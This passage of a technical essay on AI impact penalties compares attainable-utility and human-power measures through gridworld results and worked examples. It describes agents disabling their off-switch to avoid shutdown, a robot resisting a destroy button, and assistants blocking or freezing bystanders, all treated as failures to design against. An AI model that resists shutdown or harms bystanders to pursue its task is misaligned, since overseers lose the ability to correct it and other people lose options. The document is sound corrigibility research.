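The probabilities of the next states depend on the human policy for g, the AI's policy, and the average behavior of other people. C is therefore the probability that the person achieves the goal, discounted for delay. In the key example, C for entering the room equals the attainable utility in the table. If the person is equally likely to search the drawers or give up, C is half of 0.923, or about 0.46.

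Heitzig and Potham call C a hybrid of reachability and attainable utility because it is a discounted probability of attaining a goal. Like reachability, it measures whether and how soon someone can get to certain states, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is also the expected value of pursuing a goal, as in attainable utility, and that goal can be much broader than reaching one exact state. The fixed scale avoids the problem of arbitrary reward units, which AUP handles with a scaling term. Unlike the original methods, C uses whatever model of human behavior the designers supply.

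A person's *individual power* combines the capabilities for all the goals in the set:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

The exponent ζ (zeta), which must be greater than 1, determines how much the measure favors reliable options. If a person can choose either of two outcomes with certainty, and each outcome is a goal, then both capabilities are 1, ignoring delay. With ζ = 2, the sum is 1² + 1² = 2, and the person's power is log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

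Now suppose the person instead chooses between two coin tosses, each with two possible outcomes, and all four outcomes are different. Whichever outcome the person wants, they can choose the coin that might produce it, but they will get it only half the time. The sum is 4 × (½)² = 1, so the person's power is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. With ζ = 1, both situations would score 1 bit.

Heitzig and Potham derived this formula from a list of axioms. One axiom requires power to add across two independent situations, which leads to the logarithm. The reason for choosing ζ = 2 is symmetry. A person who can bring about any of k outcomes with certainty has log₂ k bits of power. If the outcome is random and the person can't influence it, the formula gives (1 − ζ) × log₂ k, which is −log₂ k when ζ = 2. The axioms allow many formulas for C, and the researchers chose the simplest.

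The human policy can change the measured ability. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who chooses from a menu of k options, each of which attains a different goal. The person picks the option that attains their goal with probability e^β / (e^β + k − 1), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. For an ideal planner, a menu of 20 options is worth log₂ 20 = 4.3 bits. With β = 2, the person picks the right option 28 percent of the time, and the same menu is worth 0.65 bits. The best menu for this person has six options and is worth 1.09 bits.

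The same effect can make it worthwhile for an AI to ask for confirmation. Suppose a person gives the wrong order 10 percent of the time and γ is 0.99. If the AI obeys immediately, the person's capability is 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891. If it asks for one confirmation and starts again when the answers differ, the person's capability rises to 0.964. For someone who never made mistakes, the question would only cause delay.

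C uses the AI's real policy, so it counts the AI's help. This can give an AI a reason to make itself hard to remove. Heitzig and Potham calculated that in most cases their robot would let people pause it but would disable a button that destroys it, because destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. To discourage dependence, they suggest that the AI's model of the world include a chance that the robot will break down at each step.

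*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) defines an earlier version of the measure, which separates what the person expects from what the AI will really do. The modeled person expects the worst action that the AI hasn't ruled out, while the AI calculates the person's chances from its actual plans. Heitzig and Potham chose this pessimistic assumption to encourage the AI to make commitments, not because they thought it realistic. Suppose a robot can do either of two tasks, and a person has two buttons to choose between them. If the robot labels the buttons and commits to the labels, a competent person has 1 bit of power. If it secretly plans what each button will do, the person can only guess, with a ½ chance of getting the task they want. The sum is then 2 × (½)² = ½, which gives −1 bit of power, less than the 0 bits the person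 has if the robot just picks a task.

### Maximizing power or guarding it

Heitzig and Potham want the AI to increase human power, so they combine it across people and over time and have the AI favor actions with a higher expected total. For two people with powers I₁ and I₂, one version of the combined figure is

P = −log₂(2^(−I₁) + 2^(−I₂))

If both people have 1 bit, P is 0. If one falls to 0 bits, P is below 0 no matter how powerful the other becomes, so the AI can't make up for taking away one person's last choice by giving the other more power.

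They recommend only *soft* maximization, in which the AI usually but not always takes the highest-scoring action. The measure almost certainly misses some aspects of power, and an AI that maximized it fully might badly damage those.

In a gridworld experiment with the earlier version, Heitzig and Potham placed a person behind a locked door that only the robot could open. The robot had no information about where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. A penalty on losses, or a floor at the person's starting level, would give the robot no reason to do this, because the door was locked from the start and leaving it locked would take nothing away from the person.

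The same measure can also be used to limit an AI that has another task. Heitzig and Potham mention a rule that long-term power must not fall below its initial level, but warn that there may be no policy that satisfies it. They also describe a rule that permits an action only if it leaves expected long-term power at least as high as it would be if people's present power continued unchanged. Within this limit, the AI could help its user with whatever they wanted.

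Even when total power is used as a limit, it can rise while a person loses an option. If a person has two certain options and the AI removes one but adds two others, power rises from 1 bit to log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, even if the person wanted the option it removed. Because the measure favors reliability, it can also rise when one goal becomes harder to attain. If two capabilities change from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.4, the sum of their squares rises from 0.50 to 0.52. A separate floor for each goal would forbid both changes.

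### Which goals to include

*Empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, avoids choosing goals by measuring how much a person can influence the world in general. In a world without chance, it is the logarithm of the number of different futures that a person's actions can bring about. But influence may not help anyone get what they want. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares two robots that assist a person with four possible goals. The first robot blocks all progress toward the goals but lets the person flip seven switches that don't affect them. Over three steps, the person can produce 8³ = 512 different histories, which gives 9 bits of empowerment. The second robot freezes the switches and lets the person attain any of the four goals. This allows only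 13 histories, or 3.7 bits, so a robot that maximized empowerment would act like the first one.

Designers who use goals have to decide what form the goals can take. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define them as sets of whole histories rather than sets of states, which allows for goals such as never entering a room. A person standing in the hall may or may not have been in the room earlier, so their current state doesn't show whether they have met that goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also drop Heitzig and Potham's requirement that every state belong to at least one goal. That requirement keeps individual power from falling below zero, because a person always has at least one goal attained. Without it, power falls to minus infinity when the person can't attain any goal in the set.

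The person's measured power also depends on how designers divide up the goals. Suppose a robot must store crates in either a study or a workshop, and the room it chooses becomes unusable. If the goals are to read in the study and to repair a bicycle in the workshop, either choice reduces the person's power from 1 bit to 0. If the designers instead count reading each of nine books in the study as a separate goal, the person starts with log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits. Blocking the study reduces this to 0, while blocking the workshop reduces it only to log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17. The more detailed list of reading goals therefore leads the robot to put the crates in the workshop.

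Giving each book a weight of 1/9 would make the two rooms equal again, but then someone has to choose the weights. Very broad goals cause the opposite problem. If the set contains a hundred goals that are always attained, such as being somewhere on Earth, losing one further goal reduces power by only 0.014 bits. A rule that forbids a loss on any single goal isn't affected by duplicates or by goals that are always attained. But if designers add a new goal, the rule can forbid an action it previously allowed, because that action may reduce the person's ability to achieve the new goal.

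Heitzig and Potham recognize that the choice of goals can distort the measure and that someone could manipulate it. They suggest instead making every possible state a goal, at least in worlds where no two histories lead to the same state. The weights then depend on how finely the AI's model divides up the world. Their 2025 paper had advised against using single states as goals, partly because such a set behaves badly when the model becomes more detailed. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that an AI that maximizes power could exploit the choice of goals. An AI that only has to prevent losses gains nothing by exaggerating people's abilities beyond the baseline, but it could still use a badly chosen set of goals to hide a loss.

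The set may also include goals that nobody should protect. If poisoning a neighbor is one of them, a robot that locks away the poison reduces its owner's power. Heitzig and Potham don't exclude harmful goals, but they expect the AI to take the neighbor's power into account and usually withhold the means of harming others.

They also suggest a compromise between treating all goals equally and trying to work out what people want. The AI would start with equal weights and adjust them as it learned which goals people have. It would then protect the goals it considered likely more than the others, so people would lose more if the AI misjudged what they wanted.

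## Penalizing any change in a person's abilities

The simplest person-measured penalty keeps the form of AUP and replaces the AI's Q-values with the person's attainable utilities. For n auxiliary goals, it is

Penalty = (1/n) × Σ_g |V(g, current, h, r) − V(g, baseline, h, r)|

Here h is again the model of how the person would act for each goal, and r is what the AI does afterwards. The AI maximizes its task reward minus λ times the penalty. The penalty is the same for a gain in the person's abilities as for a loss of the same size.

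Suppose a person who uses a wheelchair can't get into the garden because of a step. A robot earns a reward of 1 for fitting a ramp that puts the garden five moves away. With γ = 0.99, the person's attainable utility for reaching the garden rises from 0 to 0.951. If nine other auxiliary goals don't depend on the ramp, the average change across all ten goals is 0.095, and with λ = 0.5 the robot's penalty is 0.048. A robot that tore out an existing ramp would receive the same penalty.

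Shah objected to this kind of penalty in 2018, in the online discussion of Turner's first post on AUP. He wrote that it "seems pretty bad—the AI would never help us do anything." To justify the penalty, designers would need a good reason to discourage gains in a person's abilities, and AUP is the natural place to look for one.

### Why AUP penalizes gains

AUP penalizes gains so that people can still correct the AI, and Turner and colleagues illustrate this with shutdown. An AI that expects people to switch it off has a reason to disable the switch or hide, because it will earn no more task reward once it is off. Hiding raises its attainable utility for almost every auxiliary goal compared with being off, so a penalty on any change is large, while a penalty on losses alone is zero.

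Turner's first post, *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), describes a robot in the leftmost of three squares, with one auxiliary goal for being in each square. The human is 95 percent likely to switch it off. If the human would have done so, disabling the switch raises all three attainable utilities from 0 to 1, so the average change is 0.95. After scaling, the penalty is 1.9. The robot can gain at most 1 from its task, so it leaves the switch alone. It also leaves the switch alone if it first believes shutdown is very unlikely and then sees the human getting the switch ready, because the baseline changes with its beliefs.

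This works only if the comparison extends far enough into the future. Turner and colleagues consider an AI that has two steps in which to disable its off-switch, and one auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for each step the AI is on. With γ = 0.996, disabling the switch at the first step gives an attainable utility of 1/(1 − γ) = 250. Doing nothing at the first step gives 249, because the best policy for the auxiliary goal would disable the switch at the second step, so the penalty is only 1. If the AI instead simulates doing nothing until after the shutdown, it compares 250 with 0, and the penalty is 250.

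### The off-switch experiments

Turner and colleagues tested their design by changing one part of it at a time. They used five gridworlds, each with one side effect for the agent to avoid:

- Options: pushing a crate into a corner
- Damage: bumping into a person who paces back and forth
- Correction: disabling the off-switch
- Offset: rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back
- Interference: blocking a pallet on its way to a person

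An episode lasted at most 20 steps. In Correction, the agent shut down after two steps, too soon to reach the goal, unless it disabled the switch. The best result was to leave the switch alone and fail the task. All the agents in the table except the standard learner planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world.

| Agent | Baseline | Penalizes | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | Stepwise inaction | Any change | None |
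| Decrease-only AUP | Stepwise inaction | Losses | Correction |
| Inaction AUP | Inaction | Any change | Offset |
| Starting-state AUP | Starting state | Any change | Correction, Interference |
| Relative reachability | Inaction | Losses | Correction, Offset |
| Standard learner | None | Nothing | Options, Damage, Correction |

AUP and its decrease-only version differed only in how they treated gains, so the absolute value explains why their results differed in Correction. It made no difference in the other four worlds. The absolute value isn't enough by itself, since the starting-state version also disabled the switch unless λ was above 1. A version of AUP that learned by trial and error, without simulating several steps of inaction, failed Correction in the same way. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests with a stepwise baseline and an absolute value,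 but they didn't run that combination.

Krakovna and colleagues used the same off-switch world to compare penalties on losses alone (truncated penalties) with penalties on any change. Their agents learned over 10,000 episodes. For each penalty, the researchers tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that performed best. With an inaction baseline, only the agents with truncated penalties disabled the switch, whether the penalty measured reachability or attainable utility. With a starting-state baseline, no agent disabled it.

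That last result conflicts with the failure of starting-state AUP in Turner's test. The weights may explain the conflict, because Krakovna and colleagues searched for the best weight, while Turner and colleagues used 0.67 by default. The result also depends on how designers represent shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues report that the difference between truncated and absolute penalties doesn't hold in another gridworld, where interruption leaves the agent stuck in place and the episode continues.

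### Off-switches and the person's abilities

When a robot disables its off-switch, its own attainable utilities rise, but the person becomes less able to stop it. A penalty based on the person's attainable utilities can therefore count this harm as a loss, without penalizing any gain. Neither paper makes this argument, but it follows from the definition. Suppose one of ten auxiliary goals is for the robot to be off, and the person can achieve this in three moves. The person's attainable utility for this goal is 0.99³ = 0.970 if the switch works and 0 if the robot has disabled it.

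The calculation depends on every term in V. If all the auxiliary goals were like reading in the study, losing the switch would cause no measured loss. The human model h has to predict that someone who wanted the robot off would find the switch and press it. The term r should describe a robot that does nothing after its current action. If r is instead the robot's real plan, and that plan is to disable the switch at the next opportunity, then doing nothing now leaves the person just as unable to stop the robot. The penalty for disabling the switch immediately is therefore zero. This is a more extreme form of the problem in Turner's example, where the penalty was 1 instead of 250.

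The penalty for disabling the switch may also be too small. AUP heavily penalizes avoiding shutdown because shutdown takes away the AI's ability to achieve almost any goal. But disabling the switch only reduces the person's ability to achieve goals that require stopping the robot. In the example, the average loss is 0.097, so with λ = 0.5 the robot would disable the switch for any extra task reward above 0.049. Designers could give those goals more weight or set a separate floor for them. Penalizing gains as well wouldn't help, because taking the absolute value doesn't change the size of this loss.

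Measuring the person's abilities does solve a problem that Krakovna raised in the 2018 discussion. The switch in the gridworld could be a supervisor's signal, which the agent should respect, or an obstacle, which it should remove. Removing it increases the agent's abilities in both cases, so a penalty on those gains discourages both. A penalty on changes in the person's abilities discourages removing the switch only if the person could have used it to stop the agent, because otherwise they lose nothing when it is removed.

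### Interference and offsetting

The absolute value also affects how an AI responds to other people's actions and to the results of its own work. Krakovna and colleagues tested both effects in gridworlds, again with penalties on the agent's own abilities. They scaled performance so that the best possible performance scored 1 and the unsafe behavior scored 0.

In Sushi, the agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching its goal and can take either of two equally long routes, one of which knocks the person's dish off the conveyor belt. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 because it usually took the harmless route. Agents with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty scored 0 with the starting-state baseline and close to 1 with either inaction baseline. Truncated and absolute penalties gave similar results.

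The choice of baseline would matter, though, for a penalty measured on a person's abilities. With a starting-state baseline, a penalty on losses gives a robot a reason to stop anything that makes the person less able, whoever causes it. A symmetric penalty also gives it a reason to stop the person from becoming more able. If a neighbor teaches the person to drive, the person's abilities rise above their starting level, and the robot incurs a penalty at every step from then on. It could avoid this by hiding the car keys before the lessons start. *Towards a New Impact Measure* calls the general problem *clinginess*, meaning that an agent tries to suppress changes that other people or processes cause. Either inaction baseline removes this incentive.

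In Vase, the agent earns 50 for taking a vase off a belt before it breaks, and the episode lasts 20 steps. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98. With the inaction baseline, all the absolute penalties led to offsetting. Among the truncated penalties, relative reachability led to offsetting only with discounting. The undiscounted version penalizes only irreversible losses, and the agent can always put the vase back, so taking it off the belt has no penalty to offset. Truncated attainable utility avoided offsetting in some runs, which the researchers attributed to convergence problems. With the stepwise baseline, none of the penalties led to offsetting.

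An absolute penalty has this effect because the rescue lets the agent reach states it couldn't reach in the baseline. The same reasoning applies to the ramp, though here the robot takes the benefit away from a person.

Suppose the episode has 20 steps and the robot finishes the ramp at step 5. In the inaction baseline, the garden is out of reach for the whole episode, so the robot loses 0.048 at every step while the ramp is in place. If it leaves the ramp there, it is penalized 16 times and ends with 1 − 0.76 = 0.24. If it removes the ramp two steps later, it ends with 1 − 0.10 = 0.90. A robot that couldn't remove the ramp would not fit one that had to stay for 22 steps or more. With a one-sided penalty, the robot loses nothing by leaving the ramp in place.

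The robot has an incentive to remove the ramp because it receives its whole reward on completion. If it earned 0.1 for each step the ramp stayed in place, that reward would outweigh the penalty of 0.048. But many tasks end when the work is done, and the benefit to the person comes later.

The stepwise baseline solves this version of the problem. The robot incurs a penalty of 0.048 once for fitting the ramp and would incur another 0.048 for removing it. *Towards a New Impact Measure* proves that an AUP agent can never lower its total penalty by taking further actions.

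The robot can still cancel a benefit in advance. Suppose the path from the step to the garden passes through a gate, and the robot locks the gate and keeps the key before it fits the ramp. The person can't reach the garden without the ramp anyway, so locking the gate changes none of the ten attainable utilities. Fitting the ramp then changes none of them either, because the gate is locked. The robot avoids any penalty and still earns its reward, though the extra move lowers the reward's discounted value by about 0.01 at γ = 0.99. With a one-sided penalty, it would have no reason to lock the gate.

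Turner recognized this kind of *ex ante* offsetting in his post and suggested a remedy called *intent verification*. The AI gets an extra penalty for any action that doesn't make its task more attainable than doing nothing would. Locking the gate doesn't bring the robot closer to finishing the ramp, so this rule would discourage it. Turner warned that the rule may be too strict. It can also fail when a single action covers many smaller ones, such as when "install the ramp" includes locking the gate.

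### Large changes and dependence on the AI

A designer might still want to penalize gains because large changes are a warning sign. If an AI predicts that a new drug will make someone better at ninety things out of a hundred, its model may have missed a side effect. In the 2018 discussion, Turner defended AUP on similar grounds. He argued that if designers leave an AI free to gain power, their measure of impact has to be exactly right, because a very capable AI will be working against it.

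Turner's argument concerns gains in the AI's power, and it is weaker for gains in a person's abilities. The penalty reduces the AI's reward without alerting anyone to the suspicious forecast. Designers who want a warning could require the AI to report large predicted gains and wait for approval. The size of a gain is also a poor guide to danger. The ramp raises one ability from 0 to 0.951, while a faster route for someone who can already walk to the garden might raise it from 0.951 to 0.970. The first penalty is about fifty times the second, so a symmetric penalty most strongly discourages help with the abilities a person most lacks.

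A more specific worry is that the person may come to depend on the AI, as in the example of the missing key. The stepwise baseline doesn't penalize the AI for withdrawing its help, because withdrawing help is the same as doing nothing. Penalizing the original gain in the person's abilities would discourage the AI from creating the dependence.

But a symmetric penalty can also make dependence more likely. Instead of building the ramp, a robot could offer to carry the person into the garden whenever they ask, which we assume also takes five moves. If r includes the robot's future help, both kinds of help raise the person's attainable utility to 0.951, and the penalties are equal. If the robot is idle under r, as the off-switch example required, the offer adds nothing, while the ramp still adds 0.951. A robot tasked with getting the person into the garden would then incur a smaller penalty for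 carrying them than for building something they could use without it.

A one-sided penalty with an idle robot deals with part of this problem. If a person who used to drive relies on the robot for so long that they forget how, their ability without the robot falls, and the penalty includes that loss. This works only if the AI's model predicts the forgetting.

### One person's gain at another's expense

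An AI that increases its user's abilities may reduce other people's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens in small simulated worlds. Each world was a 5×5 grid with walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an AI assistant. The user and the bystander each took the shortest path to a goal square, and a new goal appeared whenever they reached one. The researchers generated the layouts at random but always placed boxes next to the user, so that the user needed help.

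The researchers trained some assistants to maximize the user's empowerment, which is the influence of the user's actions on what happens next. They trained others to help the user reach their current goal, an objective they call goal inference. Neither objective took the bystander into account. They then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. The table shows how often the bystander's empowerment was lower with the trained assistant, based on 100 layouts for each kind of assistant.

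| What the assistant could do | Maximizing the user's empowerment | Helping with the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Yang and colleagues looked at the worst layouts to see what caused the losses. One assistant pushed boxes toward the bystander's goal, then stayed on the goal square. Another built a narrow passage and stood in it. Assistants that could freeze the bystander did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. The researchers suspect that an assistant helping with a specific goal treats the bystander's movements as interference. The assistant that maximizes empowerment already models the bystander as moving at random, so it has less reason to freeze them.

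These rates don't show how often a person would become less able to achieve goals. The researchers estimated empowerment from how much a person's first move affected their position three steps later, with everyone moving at random after that first move. The rates also depend on the baseline, which was an assistant acting at random. In one layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box. This counted as a loss because a random assistant would sometimes have freed the bystander by accident. With an inaction baseline, it would not have counted as a loss.

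The experiment gives little support for penalizing the user's gain, although it shows that helping one person can unintentionally harm another. The harm is the bystander's loss, which a one-sided penalty covering everyone present would include directly. Penalizing the user's gain would also discourage the assistant from moving a box when doing so would free the user and affect nobody else.

When empowerment-maximizing assistants had more power to help, because they could move any box and not just adjacent ones, the rate of harm to the bystander fell from 56 to 31 percent. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants had more ways to help the user and so got in the bystander's way less often. If that is right, the user's gain doesn't reliably indicate how much the bystander loses.

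The researchers also tested an assistant that maximized the sum of both people's empowerment, in 110 layouts where a person had to pick up a key before entering the goal. An assistant that served only the user had reduced the bystander's empowerment in 106 of these layouts. Maximizing the sum increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly. The researchers did not test a penalty on the bystander's losses or on the user's gains, so the drawbacks of either remain unknown.

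Penalizing the user's gains could still make sense when the AI can't model everyone it affects. Yang and colleagues point out that their joint objective may require the assistant to know more about each bystander's possible actions than is realistic. A one-sided penalty has the same problem, because it can't include losses to people missing from the model. If a user asks for help gaining control of a market or a government, many of the people who would lose may be missing. Limiting the user's gain requires modeling only the user. This argument supports limiting very large gains in power over others, but not penalizing a ramp.

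### The cost to teaching, curing and repairing

Turner answered Shah's objection by arguing that people's approval makes AUP less even-handed than it looks. If people switch off an AI when they dislike what it does, any action they dislike changes the chance of shutdown. Shutdown would remove the AI's abilities, so AUP penalizes the AI more for these actions than for ones people welcome. This answer doesn't carry over to a penalty based on changes in a person's abilities, which leaves out the AI's own. It also only raises the penalty for unwelcome actions, without removing the penalty for helpful ones.

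A better defense is that the task reward can outweigh the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Designers can weight the penalty so that it exceeds the small gain from breaking a vase to take a shortcut, but not the large reward for the omelette. Similarly, a robot that gets a reward of 1 for fitting a ramp will still fit it despite a single penalty of 0.048. With a suitable weight and a stepwise baseline, an AI could still teach, cure and repair when that is its task.

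But the penalty would affect how the AI did these things. Suppose a tutoring system earns a reward of 1 if a pupil passes an exam, and there are a hundred auxiliary goals. Drilling the pupil on the expected answers raises the attainable utility of one goal by 0.6. Explaining the method raises that of twenty goals by 0.6 each, because the pupil can use it elsewhere. With λ = 2, the penalty is 0.012 for drilling and 0.24 for explaining. If both get the pupil through the exam equally fast, the system will choose drilling at any λ above zero. Likewise, an AI rewarded for bringing down a fever would choose a drug that does only that over one that also cures the infection. A one-sided penalty would give the AI no reason to avoid these extra benefits.

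A commenter on Turner's later work worried that if AUP stopped an AI from making its user more powerful, people would have a reason to build and use AIs without it. Turner replied that the idealized version of AUP doesn't penalize the user's gains directly, but agreed that impact penalties create pressure to cut corners. A symmetric penalty on changes in the person's abilities does penalize those gains directly.

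The absolute value causes the most harm when doing nothing would lead to disaster. In the 2018 discussion, Krakovna objected that AUP penalizes an agent as much for preventing an event as for causing it. Her example was again a car that crashes if the AI does nothing. The penalty for preventing the crash grows with how bad the crash would be, so if it would be bad enough, the AI scores higher by letting it happen.

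This problem is more direct when the penalty measures people's abilities. Suppose the AI gets a reward of 1 for arriving, each passenger's average attainable utility is 0.8 if they survive and 0 if they don't, and the penalty adds up over passengers. With λ = 0.5, the penalty for steering around one dangerous bend is 0.4 per passenger. With two passengers, the AI steers and ends with 0.2, but with three it would end with −0.2, so it does nothing and lets the car crash. If the penalty covered only losses, there would be no penalty for steering.

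Turner suggested that the AI could start a self-driving car with a single action, so that the drive would be compared with never setting out. Krakovna replied that this brings back problems of the inaction baseline, because the AI would be penalized for people's reactions to the car. She added that an AI can't always predict when doing nothing will become dangerous.

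## Rules that forbid only losses

Designers who want an AI to be free to teach, cure and repair can limit the losses it causes but not the gains. They still have to decide whether a large enough task reward can justify a loss, and whether a gain for one goal can make up for a loss for another.

### One penalty and two floors

In the formulas below, V_g is the person's attainable utility for goal g. As before, it depends on a model of how the person would act and on what the AI does afterwards.

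A one-sided penalty is the person's average loss across the n auxiliary goals:

Penalty = (1/n) × Σ_g max(V_g(baseline) − V_g(current), 0)

The AI maximizes its task reward minus λ times this penalty, so it will still take away an ability if doing so increases the task reward enough.

An *average floor* limits which actions the AI may choose. It permits an action only if

(1/n) × Σ_g V_g(current) ≥ (1/n) × Σ_g V_g(baseline)

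The AI then chooses the permitted action with the highest task reward. No reward justifies breaking the rule, but the AI may take away one ability if it adds at least as much to the others.

A *per-goal floor* permits an action only if V_g(current) ≥ V_g(baseline) for every goal g. Neither a high task reward nor a gain for another goal can justify a loss.

These rules and the symmetric penalty all depend on two numbers. L is the person's average loss, counting gains as zero, and G is their average gain, counting losses as zero.

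| Rule | Effect on the AI |
|---|---|
| Symmetric penalty | Loses λ × (G + L) |
| One-sided penalty | Loses λ × L |
| Average floor | May act only if G ≥ L |
| Per-goal floor | May act only if L = 0 |

An action that meets the per-goal floor therefore also meets the average floor and incurs no one-sided penalty. With a very high λ, the one-sided penalty works much like the per-goal floor, as long as the AI has some action that causes no loss. If every action causes some loss, an AI with the penalty will accept a small one, while an AI with the floor has no permitted action. With a stepwise inaction baseline, the AI always has a permitted action, because doing nothing meets the floor exactly.

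Krakovna and colleagues chose a penalty over a fixed constraint for their method. They argued that constraints work well when designers know exactly what the AI must avoid, but are too inflexible for general use. For example, an AI that must always be able to return to its starting state could never make an omelette, however high the reward.

A penalty protects people only as long as the task reward stays in the range that the designers expected. If every attainable utility lies between 0 and 1, the average loss can't exceed 1, so the penalty for a single action can't exceed λ. An AI that could earn more than λ from an action would take it even if the person lost every ability. A floor would still hold, provided the AI predicts the losses correctly.

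A per-goal floor usually needs a small tolerance, because otherwise a robot couldn't stand in a doorway for a moment. How much total loss this tolerance allows depends on the baseline. If the AI may reduce each ability by 0.01 at every step, compared with doing nothing at that step, it could reduce one from 0.8 to 0.5 in thirty steps without breaking the rule. If the baseline is what would have happened had the AI never acted, no ability can fall more than 0.01 below it.

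### Rewarding the lower of two values

Designers can also write a one-sided penalty as a bonus. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, studied the same arrangement as in the kitchen experiment: the robot finishes first, then receives a bonus based on how well other people can expect to do. One version of the bonus uses

min(V(s′), V(s₀))

where V(s₀) is a person's expected reward from the state in which the robot started, and V(s′) is the same person's expected reward from the state it leaves behind.

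This gives the same incentive as a penalty on losses because

min(V(s′), V(s₀)) = V(s₀) − max(V(s₀) − V(s′), 0)

The right-hand side equals the lower of V(s₀) and V(s′). If the person ends up worse off, it is V(s₀) − (V(s₀) − V(s′)) = V(s′). Otherwise, the maximum is 0 and the right-hand side is V(s₀). With V(s₀) = 0.5, for example, a final value of 0.1 gives a bonus of 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, while a final value of 0.9 gives 0.5. The robot can't change V(s₀), so the only part of the bonus it can affect is the loss.

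The robot again averages over several possible value functions V, weighted by probability. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues multiply the robot's task reward by a *caring coefficient*, α₁, and the bonus by another, α₂. The ratio α₂/α₁ serves the same purpose as λ, so a robot with a low α₂ will still harm people if the task reward is high enough.

They also tried a bonus equal to the expected value of V(s′) itself, which rewards the robot for making people better off. The minimum removes that incentive. In one of their gridworlds, a robot trained with the minimum leaves a doll in place because moving it would put it farther from one of the people who want it.

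The two forms aren't quite equivalent when the robot discounts later rewards. Suppose the person loses 1 point for every step they take and needs ten steps, so V(s₀) = −10. A robot that harms nobody still receives a "bonus" of −10 when it finishes. With α₂ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bonus is worth −9.04 if the robot finishes after ten steps and −8.18 if it finishes after twenty, so the robot has a reason to delay. A penalty on losses would be zero no matter when the robot finished.

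Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues recognized that their bonuses could discourage a robot from finishing. For the version that uses expected value, they proved that this problem disappears if there is no discounting, every step has a negative task reward, and the robot can finish. A robot that never finished would then collect an infinite loss, while finishing would keep the loss finite. The same argument works for the version that uses the minimum.

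Designers also have to decide how to treat chance. Suppose a person's attainable utility for cooking is 0.8, and a robot offers to rewire the stove. Rewiring has a 90 percent chance of raising the value to 0.95 and a 10 percent chance of ruining the stove and reducing the value to 0. The expected value after rewiring is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, so a floor on expected ability permits it. The minimum applies to the state the robot actually reaches, so it counts the 10 percent chance of losing 0.8 as an expected penalty of 0.08. Designers who want a floor to forbid such gambles have to apply it to each possible outcome instead of the average.

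### Four plans for one home

An invented example shows how the rules differ. A person has four goals: cooking, reaching the workshop, phoning a friend and using an archive. A robot can do nothing or carry out one of four plans. The table shows the person's attainable utility for each goal after each plan.

| Plan | Cook | Reach the workshop | Phone a friend | Use the archive | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
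| Do nothing | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Block the workshop | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Repair the lift | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Rearrange the flat | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.775 |
| Replace the kitchen with an archive | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

With doing nothing as the baseline, the rules give these results:

| Plan | Mean absolute change | Mean loss | Average floor | Per-goal floor |
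|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block the workshop | 0.1 | 0.1 | Forbids | Forbids |
| Repair the lift | 0.25 | 0 | Permits | Permits |
| Rearrange the flat | 0.325 | 0.025 | Permits | Forbids |
| Replace the kitchen with an archive | 0.3 | 0.15 | Permits | Forbids |

The symmetric penalty is 2.5 times as high for repairing the lift as for blocking the workshop, although the repair harms nobody. Suppose λ = 2 and the robot earns a task reward of 0.3 for either plan. After the penalty, its net reward is 0.1 for blocking the workshop and −0.2 for repairing the lift, so it blocks the workshop.

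With a one-sided penalty and the same λ, the robot keeps the full 0.3 for repairing the lift and 0.1 for blocking the workshop, so it repairs the lift. But if the repair isn't part of its task and earns nothing, the robot will block the workshop, which either floor would prevent, because 0.1 is better than the zero it gets for doing nothing.

Replacing the kitchen has the highest one-sided penalty because it causes the largest loss in the table. The average floor still permits it, because the person gains as much for the archive as they lose for cooking, but forbids blocking the workshop, which causes a smaller loss.

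The per-goal floor permits only the repair. It forbids rearranging the flat because cooking would become slightly harder, even though rearranging gives the person the highest average ability. Many people would accept that exchange, and the main dispute about per-goal floors is whether a rule should forbid it.

### When one ability replaces another

Replacing the kitchen swaps the values for two goals, 0.8 and 0.2, without changing the total. Krakovna and colleagues described the same problem with penalizing reductions in empowerment, which measures how much someone's actions can influence the future. If an action makes one state unreachable and another reachable, empowerment can stay the same, so the loss goes unpenalized. In their example, an agent replaces the sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase. Relative reachability would count the loss, because it compares each state with the baseline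 separately before averaging.

Measures based on goals can have this problem too. Heitzig and Potham require their measure of individual power to satisfy a *neutrality* axiom, under which power depends only on how many goals have each level of capability, not on which goals they are. If we treat the numbers in the table as capabilities, the sum of their squares is 1.18 both before and after the robot replaces the kitchen. The person's power therefore stays at about 0.24 bits, and a floor on power would permit the exchange.

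A per-goal floor also treats all goals equally, but it applies to each goal separately, so gaining a new archive can't compensate for losing a kitchen.

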